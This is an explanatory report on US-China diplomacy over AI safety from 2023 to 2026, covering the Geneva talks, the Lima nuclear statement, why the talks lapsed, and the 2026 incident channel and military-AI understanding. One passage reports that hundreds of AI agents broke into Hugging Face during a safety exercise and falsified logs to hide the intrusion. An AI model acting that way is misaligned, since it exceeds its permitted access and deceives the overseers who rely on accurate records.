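# China and Western Cooperation on AI Safety: The US-China Talks and the Dispute over China's Place

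## What AI safety cooperation means and where the dispute lies

AI safety cooperation is joint work by governments or researchers to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It ranges from one-day talks between two delegations to treaties that limit what anyone may build. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) credits the United States and China together with most of the world's progress in AI. They also compete for the lead, and the American government restricts the technology that China may buy. The dispute is over whether China can be a partner in AI safety with countries that treat it as their main rival.

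Official talks between Washington and Beijing on AI risk lapsed after a single meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, but Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart them in 2026.

In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, officials speak for their governments. Unofficial talks bring together experts who have no government mandate. Diplomats call these Track 2, or Track 1.5 when officials also attend in a private capacity. News coverage often blurs the difference, but scientists at an unofficial meeting can agree to much bolder measures than their governments would, because their agreement binds no one else.

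Most of the worry is about frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Since 2026 American officials have also spoken of "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers usually use that term for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) that Trump prefers the term because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake".

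### Five levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" on AI safety is too broad a term for a yes-or-no answer to be meaningful. Its forms can be sorted by how much each side must give the other: exchanging views, reporting incidents to each other, sharing test methods, doing joint research, and accepting binding limits. The claim that China "has no place" in AI safety means something different at each level.

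Exchanging views is the least demanding form of cooperation. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list the Chinese state news agency published after the September summit in Washington, includes a new China-U.S. AI Dialogue, in which the two governments are to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House fact sheet described it in almost the same terms, with SI in place of AI. Delegates disclose little beyond their own account of the risks. Excluding China from this kind of cooperation would mean that the governments don't meet at all, so the case for exclusion has to rest on some harm from the meeting itself. One modest harm is that a government can also use a meeting about risk to air a trade grievance. Manoj Harjani noted in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore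 school of international studies, that Beijing's public summary of the Geneva meeting included a stern complaint about American technology restrictions.

Reporting incidents to each other is harder, because each side has to admit that something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel through which their governments are to tell each other about serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, explains what this requires in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American state broadcaster VOA. Each government first needs a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger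 is an autonomous agent, an AI system that acts on its own over a network, accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission.

This has already happened, though not between the two countries. VOA described how nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Those agents ran on American models, so Beijing needs the channel too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent did this to a Chinese hospital and China had been left out, American officials would have no agreed way to say quickly that nobody ordered the attack.

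Sharing test methods means telling the other side how to find out whether a model is dangerous. Such testing is the daily work of an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that studies the risks of advanced models. On 10 November 2026, before the presidents met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was only a plan. The argument for excluding China is stronger for test methods than for other kinds of cooperation, because a detailed test of whether a model can break into a power grid may also teach its reader something about building a model that can. Someone could support both a dialogue and an incident channel and still want to share tests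 only among allies.

In joint research, scientists from both countries would work on the same problem. The nearest example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of discussions between American and Chinese scientists. Siddiqui and colleagues describe two statements from these discussions. The Ditchley Statement called for coordinated global action on AI risks, and the later Beijing Statement set "red lines", among them AI systems that replicate on their own or deceive regulators. The dialogues produced agreed texts rather than experiments, so they are research only in a loose sense. Exclusion at this level would mostly affect individuals, by limiting who can get a visa, attend a conference or co-author a paper with an American.

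Binding limits are rules that both states commit to keep. They raise the problem of verification, or how each state can check that the other is complying. The closest the two governments have come to such limits is a spoken understanding. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

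The missing text is a problem because Bessent's description can be read two ways. He spoke of "any military decisions" and, in the same sentence, of "major military actions". A rule about any decision would cover the routine sorting of targets and intelligence, while a rule about major actions might leave that work to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

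The demand to exclude China is self-defeating at this level, since China would have no duty to keep a limit that left it out. Anyone who wants binding limits has to persuade both governments, and in late 2026 the American president was the one rejecting them in public. Trump declared at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Before the September summit, he had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, as Khaleej Times reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

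### What each capital means by "safety"

American and Chinese officials can sign the same sentence about AI safety and mean different things by it, partly because of translation. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety", in the sense of preventing accidents, and "security", in the sense of protection against enemies or threats to the state, so an English translator has to choose between them. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reported that Xi, meeting Trump in Shenzhen, urged both countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026), an Indian report that quoted Xinhua, used "security risks". Both appear to translate the same remark. An English reader of the Global Times version will probably think of a malfunctioning system, and a reader of the other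 will think of spies and hackers.

The deeper disagreement is over what belongs on the agenda. Washington has focused on frontier risks and misuse. The White House under President Joe Biden announced the Geneva meeting as an exchange on how each government understands and addresses "the risks of advanced AI systems". The Trump administration then avoided the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Siddiqui and colleagues quote this line as the most notable shift between the two administrations.

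Despite the change of vocabulary, the subject has changed less than Vance's line might suggest. Bessent has listed topics for talks with China that a Biden official could also have proposed. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he said the talks could cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

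Chinese officials also talk about loss of control. In Shenzhen, Xi urged that AI always remain under human control, and he had said much the same at the White House in September. Unlike Washington, Beijing also calls for access to the technology and a right to develop, meaning that poorer countries and China itself should share in AI's benefits. According to the same Yeni Şafak report, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the new dialogue as a pathway to AI "for good and for all" and asked for the United Nations to have a central role in a fairer system of global governance.

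Access to technology mainly means access to chips. US export controls limit Chinese users' purchases of advanced chips and access to them. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued new rules against remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Bessent treats such measures as a separate matter, saying that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". But a Chinese official who considers access to technology part of good AI governance has little reason to accept that separation, and can fairly bring up chips in a meeting the Americans called to discuss runaway agents.

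Siddiqui and colleagues tried to measure how far the United States and China differ on AI risk. They read 44 government and company documents from the two countries in the original languages, tagged each passage by the risk or policy it dealt with, and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Overlap was strong on, for example, the need to tell users enough about an AI system and its outputs.

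This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers gathered the documents in April 2024, and one of the main American ones, Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force. Two authors rated the overlap in each case by their own judgement and discussed disagreements, but they did not calculate a formal measure of reliability. They excluded international declarations to capture what each country tells its own public, which makes the agreement harder to dismiss as diplomatic politeness. The agreement is still only in what officials and companies wrote, and a government can describe a risk well without acting on it.

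### Three positions and four questions of fact

Some people would keep China out of AI safety cooperation, or would have democracies agree among themselves before approaching Beijing. Pax Silica is a similar grouping for supply chains, which is US-led and non-binding and does not include China. Bessent does not oppose talks, but he has made one argument that supports this position. He said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks.

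Others would talk to China only about dangers both countries share. Most of the specialists VOA consulted about the incident channel lean this way. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship will allow.

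The remaining position is that China should be a full member that helps write the rules and has a duty to keep them. Beijing holds this position, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded on its initiative, opened in Shanghai in July 2026. Some Western advocates of joint limits also hold it, for the more practical reason that limits on frontier models cannot work if they don't cover both leading countries. Some expectations in China are much more optimistic than McGuire's. A commentary that Fudan University (2026) published after Trump's visit to Beijing in May called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

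Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how far democracies should deal with an authoritarian state on a technology as powerful as AI. Evidence will not settle that part, but it can help answer four other questions that the positions depend on.

Part of the dispute is whether China acts on severe AI risks at home. If Chinese regulators do not make their own companies look for dangerous capabilities and report accidents, Chinese diplomats have little to offer abroad, and China would have no reports to share through an incident channel. Triolo's requirement of domestic reporting applies equally to Washington.

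Part of the dispute is whether safety cooperation would pass on capabilities to China. Export controls would be less effective if China could obtain through joint safety work what it cannot buy. But China has other ways to get the same knowledge, such as distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The risk therefore depends on how much cooperation would add to these, which will surely differ between a phone line and a shared laboratory.

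It is unclear whether the two governments can trust or check each other's promises. An understanding stated only in a Treasury Secretary's television interview has no written terms that an inspector could check. A written agreement would still need a verification method that both militaries would accept.

How much an alliance without China can achieve depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. If the allies are far enough ahead, rules among themselves might cover most of the danger for some years. If Chinese developers are close behind, those rules leave much of the danger uncovered, and more still if the developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Even people who have worked on the American side describe the gap differently. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", while McGuire, speaking of AI as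 a whole, says China remains close enough to believe it can catch up.

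## The official talks of 2023 and 2024 and why they lapsed

### From Woodside to Geneva

On 15 November 2023 President Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, but they did not settle what the talks would cover. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on the subject, which says the leaders affirmed the need "to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve ..." through government talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), listed "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among the things the presidents had agreed to promote, next to a working group on narcotics. The ministry's long account did not connect AI with risk or safety. The two governments could therefore have left Woodside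 with different ideas of whether they had promised to discuss the dangers of AI or AI in general.

The ministry also reported that Xi had complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were stifling China's technology and denying its people their right to development. The two leaders were therefore already in dispute over chips on the day they agreed to talk. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, noted at the time that the form and substance of the talks were both unclear, and that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one.

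The two governments first met for the AI talks six months after the Woodside summit, although officials had already spent months preparing before the summit, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The two governments kept other promises from the summit sooner. Their top generals spoke by telephone in December and lower-level military officials met in January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). Both governments had attended the Bletchley summit on AI in Britain at the start of November 2023, two weeks before Woodside, and they also discussed AI at the United Nations before the new talks began. An American official said that Washington had "negotiated very hard" with Beijing over an AI resolution that the General Assembly passed in March.

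In May the two governments still described the agenda for their meeting differently. The White House announcement covered only the risks of advanced AI systems. The Chinese foreign ministry's version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), added global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase broad enough to include export controls.

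American officials tried to limit the scope of the talks beforehand. One told reporters that the talks were not about "any form of technical collaboration" or joint frontier research and that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). Officials at the same briefing ruled out a joint statement and would not say whether the delegations would discuss keeping AI out of nuclear command.

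US officials saw reasons to meet even with so much excluded. One compared the meeting to Cold War contacts with the Soviet Union, which continued because both sides wanted to avoid nuclear war. Another told Breaking Defense that the United States was competing with China to shape the rules for AI, but also wanted to find out whether every country could accept some of them. Radio Free Asia's source expected the results to influence later rounds. The Biden administration thus planned Geneva as the first in a series of meetings, and a modest start was reasonable as long as another meeting would follow.

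### One day in Geneva

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security on the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Their colleagues came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers export controls.

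Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese side. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2024), he brought officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (an economic planning body) and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services. The Communist Party's foreign affairs office also took part. Neither government listed its defence ministry as a participant.

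Outsiders know little about what the delegates said. China-US Focus, which gave the most specific account of the Chinese position, reported that Yang's delegation sought to reverse the tightening limits on technology transfers and proposed joint AI research and development projects. If that is right, the Chinese side asked for the two things Washington had ruled out in advance.

The Americans in turn raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in their Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, that the White House spokesperson did not say what kind of misuse she meant or who else was responsible. An official had told reporters beforehand that the delegation would bring up the Chinese military's growing use of AI, so she may well have meant that. She could also have meant China's digital surveillance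 of its own citizens.

The two governments issued no joint statement, and each published its own summary the next day. The table compares the White House summary with the English version of China's, taken from the state broadcaster CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Point | American summary | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the meeting | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
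| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance, other issues of concern, and ways to promote AI's development |
| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy | Beneficial, safe and fair |
| Global rules | Consensus built on safe, secure and trustworthy AI; no mention of the UN | The UN as the main channel, leading to a global framework and standards |
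| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China in AI |
| Joint conclusions | None | AI brings both opportunities and risks; both sides will carry out what the presidents agreed |
| What comes next | The United States affirms the need for open lines of communication | No date or topic for another meeting |

The summaries agree on tone and on the word "safe", but differ most on whether the two sides concluded anything together. In the Chinese text, both governments reaffirm the presidents' agreement from the previous November, while in the American text only the United States affirms that communication should continue, leaving unclear whether China wanted to meet again. Neither text covers nuclear weapons, military AI or what to do after an accident, and neither commits anyone to a task before the next meeting.

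English versions of the Chinese complaint also varied in strength. CGTN reported that China had stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression", whereas Geopolitechs translated the same passage as a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure". Timing gave the complaint some of its force, as Reuters had reported earlier that month that the Biden administration was considering controls on advanced AI models as well as on chips. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences cited both this plan and the American press briefing, whose limits had reassured an audience in Washington, as signs that American hardliners would not change their attitude.

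### A promised second round and the Lima statement

A second round got as far as an agreement in principle. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs then announced, in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), that the two sides had agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentioned "progress and next steps" on several subjects, including AI safety and risk, but did not mention a second round. By contrast, both governments recorded their plan for a call between regional military commanders.

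Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the US election. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudence in developing AI for military use, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Sullivan said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

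This time the two governments published nearly the same words, though Beijing did so in two texts. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints the formal Chinese summary beside the American one. The Chinese summary has the nuclear sentence but not the passages on AI risks and military AI. A foreign ministry spokesperson supplied both passages a day after the meeting, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Quotations of the Chinese position on military AI in general therefore have to come from this later text.

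The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and the word "AI" appears only in the sentences around it. It would still allow software to warn of an incoming missile or recommend a response to a commander, as long as a person makes the final choice. It does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance.

The statement on human control of nuclear weapons is not legally binding. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated when and where to announce the policy, and each had its own reasons for following it. Sullivan told reporters that nobody had feared an imminent handover of nuclear weapons to AI and called human control "a good place to start", according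 to The Edge Singapore. The statement's value is that a leader of either country who wanted to reverse the policy would have to contradict a public promise.

Washington had sought that promise for some time and had made its own commitment in 2022. Sullivan later said in a speech that the White House would seek a global accord requiring a human in any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In early May 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly urged China to match the American commitment, according to RSIS. Beijing had long resisted nuclear arms talks, and it suspended separate arms control discussions with Washington that year.

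It is doubtful that the Geneva talks contributed much to the Lima statement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the May meeting with producing it. But Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024), in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, a Reuters report from Lima, wrote that the Geneva talks were not thought to have covered nuclear decisions. Neither government's summary of the talks mentions the subject, so American pressure through other channels is the better explanation. The talks may have helped by making AI an ordinary topic between the two governments, but that is hard to show.

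### Why no second meeting followed

After Lima, the two governments held no dedicated meeting on AI risk for the rest of 2024 or in 2025. Beijing had openly announced that it was suspending arms control talks, but neither government announced that the AI talks were suspended or over, so any explanation of why they lapsed has to rely partly on inference.

The chip dispute is the best documented of the proposed causes, at least in the sense that the two sides clearly quarrelled over it. Xi raised it at Woodside, Yang's delegation raised it in Geneva, and Wang told Sullivan in August to end the "suppression" of Chinese technology. *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (The Public's Radio, 2024) reported that Xi used the Lima meeting to attack the American policy of "small yard, high fences", meaning strict controls on a supposedly narrow set of technologies.

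Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* explains why American officials could not simply raise the subject in another forum. Many Chinese experts considered the risks on Washington's list abstract or distant, while export controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Some suspected that talk of safety was a way to keep China in second place. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2026) adds that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" trade in 2024 and argues that it should do so again. Beijing therefore had little prospect of getting what it most wanted from the talks.

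The claim that the chip dispute ended the talks is still only an inference, and two facts count against it. Beijing announced that it had agreed to a second round three months after Geneva, while the controls were in place. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that the two countries agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks again. They had not settled the dispute. The dispute probably made a second meeting less valuable, but it did not make one impossible.

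Others blame the choice of delegates. According to Singer, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks and China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise describe a mismatch that pulled the discussion towards politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* disagrees about the American delegation, describing technical expertise as "sorely lacking" in Geneva and counting the National Security Council and State Department officials as generalists too.

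The published record supports parts of each account. A specialist in relations with America led the Chinese delegation, and specialists in technology policy led the American one. But China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries and its main internet regulator. Nobody has published a full list of names, so it is hard to say how much either team knew about testing a frontier model. MacCarthy and Schonander's account needs some caution because they write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's summary supports.

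Even a bad mismatch between the delegations better explains why a meeting was disappointing than why another never followed, because Washington and Beijing could have sent different people the next time.

The timing supports the American election as one explanation. When Wang and Sullivan agreed to hold a second round at "an appropriate time", the vote was about ten weeks away, so Beijing could wait to see who won. RSIS had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks altogether. Waiting would have been sensible, but there is no direct evidence that Chinese officials delayed for this reason. The election also does not explain the whole gap, since Biden remained in office for eight months after Geneva.

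Asia Society reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department position behind it survived the change of US administration in January 2025. It blames Washington's reliance on a few diplomats and White House staff instead of an agency with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. A new president brings in new White House staff, so a channel run from there continues only if the new team wants it.

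The new Trump administration had other priorities. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open-weight models for their "geostrategic value", as MacCarthy and Schonander note. Neither shows that officials considered the promised second round and decided against it; they may simply have neglected it. The administration reversed course in 2026 after, in MacCarthy and Schonander's account, a new American model found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. This suggests that in 2025 officials saw no danger urgent enough to make them call Beijing.

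The talks most likely lapsed because the US administration changed and nobody in the new one had a reason to resume them. The chip dispute and the poor match between the delegations mattered earlier, because they kept the Geneva meeting from producing any result that either side would have missed.

The lack of a joint document made the talks easy to drop. Geneva produced no common list of risks, no tasks and no date, so Trump's officials could let the talks lapse without breaking an agreement. The Lima statement lasted longer, although it was only a sentence, which both governments had published. In 2026 Asia Society was still calling it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia. Only the Chinese account of the August meeting mentioned a second round of talks, and no official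 in Washington ever had to explain why it had not taken place.

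## The return of official talks in 2026

### From the Beijing agreement to the September trade talks

In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, and he and Xi agreed there that their governments would talk about AI. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a press conference on 19 May that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and would launch a government-to-government dialogue (Gong, 2026, *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*). Guo was answering a question about press reports that the presidents had discussed AI regulation. His reply, printed in Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*, included no date, agenda or names and did not mention the earlier dialogue that had lapsed. He also said that the two "major AI powers" should promote the technology's development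 as well as its governance, two aims the Chinese delegation had already raised together in Geneva.

Both presidents had reasons to agree that had little to do with dangerous AI. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, described Beijing as trying to head off new American tariffs and export controls and to buy time. Trump's reasons are harder to establish. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve discussions on AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough could make Washington less willing to talk when talks would matter most.

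By late July the two governments had still not met. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the first session was planned for September, before Xi's planned visit to the United States on the 24th, but officials had not settled the dates. The session was to cover the risks of frontier models and the tensions from competing to build them. Asia Times (2026) also listed the protection of intellectual property, a long-standing American grievance against China. Neither government explained the delay, but it was not unusual. The Biden administration had needed six months after the Woodside summit to hold talks in Geneva.

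According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington wanted the talks because the Trump administration was afraid of losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The dates don't fit well, because Trump had agreed to the dialogue two months before that conference. The same commentators expected Washington to tighten its technology controls further, and it did.

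The promised exchange took place the weekend before Xi's visit, as part of a round of trade negotiations. KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026) places the round in New York. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the two trade teams. In China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Xinhua called the AI discussion "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent focused on setting up the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

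AI had therefore moved to a different part of the American government. The National Security Council and the State Department had run the Geneva talks and refused to negotiate on technology controls, but in 2026 the Treasury Secretary discussed AI in the same round of meetings as tariffs. AI was now part of a channel that already met regularly and that both presidents cared about, which the Geneva talks never were. This also made it easier for either side to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. But the arrangement still depends heavily on Bessent, and if he left or lost Trump's confidence, the AI talks could lapse for much the same reason as before.

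### Two texts from the Washington summit

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit late on the night of 25 September. Beijing followed on the 26th with a list of eight outcomes. AI is seventh, between drug enforcement and the arrival of two giant pandas at Atlanta's zoo.

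The two passages on AI are three sentences each and almost identical. Both announce a new dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a date for the next exchange, and an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The matching texts are an improvement on Geneva, after which the two sides published very different summaries. Officials must have negotiated the wording together, or come close to it.

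The phrase "risks and benefits" is also closer to China's agenda for the Geneva talks, which went beyond risks, than to the American one. It may not have been a concession, though, because the broader phrase suits Trump, who talks far more about AI's benefits than its dangers.

Two of the remaining small differences in wording affect what each government can later claim. The White House wrote that the two countries "established" the dialogue, as quoted by The Korea Times, while in the Chinese text they "agree on the establishment" of it. The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its list, promised it "in November 2026". The American wording could be read as promising a meeting before November begins, while the Chinese wording allows one as late as November 30.

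Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already happened, presumably the discussion in New York. But Yeni Şafak understood the American side to mean that the November talks would be the first, so it is unclear how many sessions the dialogue has had.

The two governments also use different names for the dialogue, which Washington calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and its own documents continued to use "AI". The name itself matters little, but Beijing avoided confirming an agreement that the White House had announced, which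 is a reason for caution about later agreements that only American officials have described.

Both texts leave out many details. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to AFP who would be at each end. The channel has no opening date. Neither AI passage names an agency to lead the dialogue, sets how often it should meet, assigns any tasks or creates a technical working group, which would have brought in people who test models professionally. Neither covers military AI.

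The two armed forces separately promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The Chinese statement lists this promise outside the eight outcomes. An AI incident involving a military network could plausibly fall under the memorandum, the new AI channel or both. The published texts do not specify which line commanders should use.

Guo said on 28 September that the dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, the principles the presidents had adopted for the whole relationship. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing visit had listed only fairness and reciprocity. According to Wang Qi's (2026) Global Times report, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained that fairness meant, among other things, that neither country should pursue "unilateral absolute advantages".

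That definition is hard to reconcile with American policy. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead because he regards it as a defence, and Trump said the day after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese delegates could use Wang Yi's definition to argue that the American lead is itself unfair. American delegates would presumably answer that the dialogue is about accidents and misuse, and the September texts allow both positions.

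### Bessent's plans for November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said in prepared remarks that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, which would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected exchanges on testing practices and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and he confirmed the plan for a channel to warn of serious incidents, The Straits Times reported.

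This went well beyond the September texts. An exchange of testing practices is much more specific than an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and an outsider could later find out whether it had happened. But Bessent said only that he expected it, and no Chinese official is on record as promising it. Bessent also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. Much of the speech was about trade, including tariff cuts and Chinese purchases of American farm goods.

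The incident channel was still unfinished a week later. AFP wrote on the eve of the Shenzhen summit that Trump and Xi would try to bring it "closer to fruition". Nearly two months after they agreed to create it, nobody had publicly defined what counted as an incident. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

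Trump and Xi met on 19 November beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting lasted about an hour and continued over an unplanned lunch that kept Russian President Vladimir Putin waiting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. Their departments had helped draft the chip restrictions announced three days earlier, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

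The account China published that evening has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the technology's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Elsewhere in the account, Xinhua wrote that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but on AI it reported what Xi thought both countries should do, without recording Trump's answer. Bloomberg's summary, that both sides "pledged greater cooperation" on AI, is therefore stronger than the English version of the Chinese account. That version does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel, testing or military uses of AI.

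The US government had not published its own account when Bloomberg's report appeared. The claim about military AI came from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC on 20 November after returning from China. He first wavered between "any military decisions" and "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported.

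The last version is the narrowest. It would require a person to approve the launch of an operation, but it could let a machine choose targets once the operation was under way. It also covers only major operations, and Bessent did not say what makes an operation major. Because his versions differ, a general or lawyer applying the agreement would first have to choose which one to follow.

Bessent introduced that version with the words "when it says", which could suggest he had a document in mind. If one exists, neither government had released it by 24 November, when VOA reported on the agreement.

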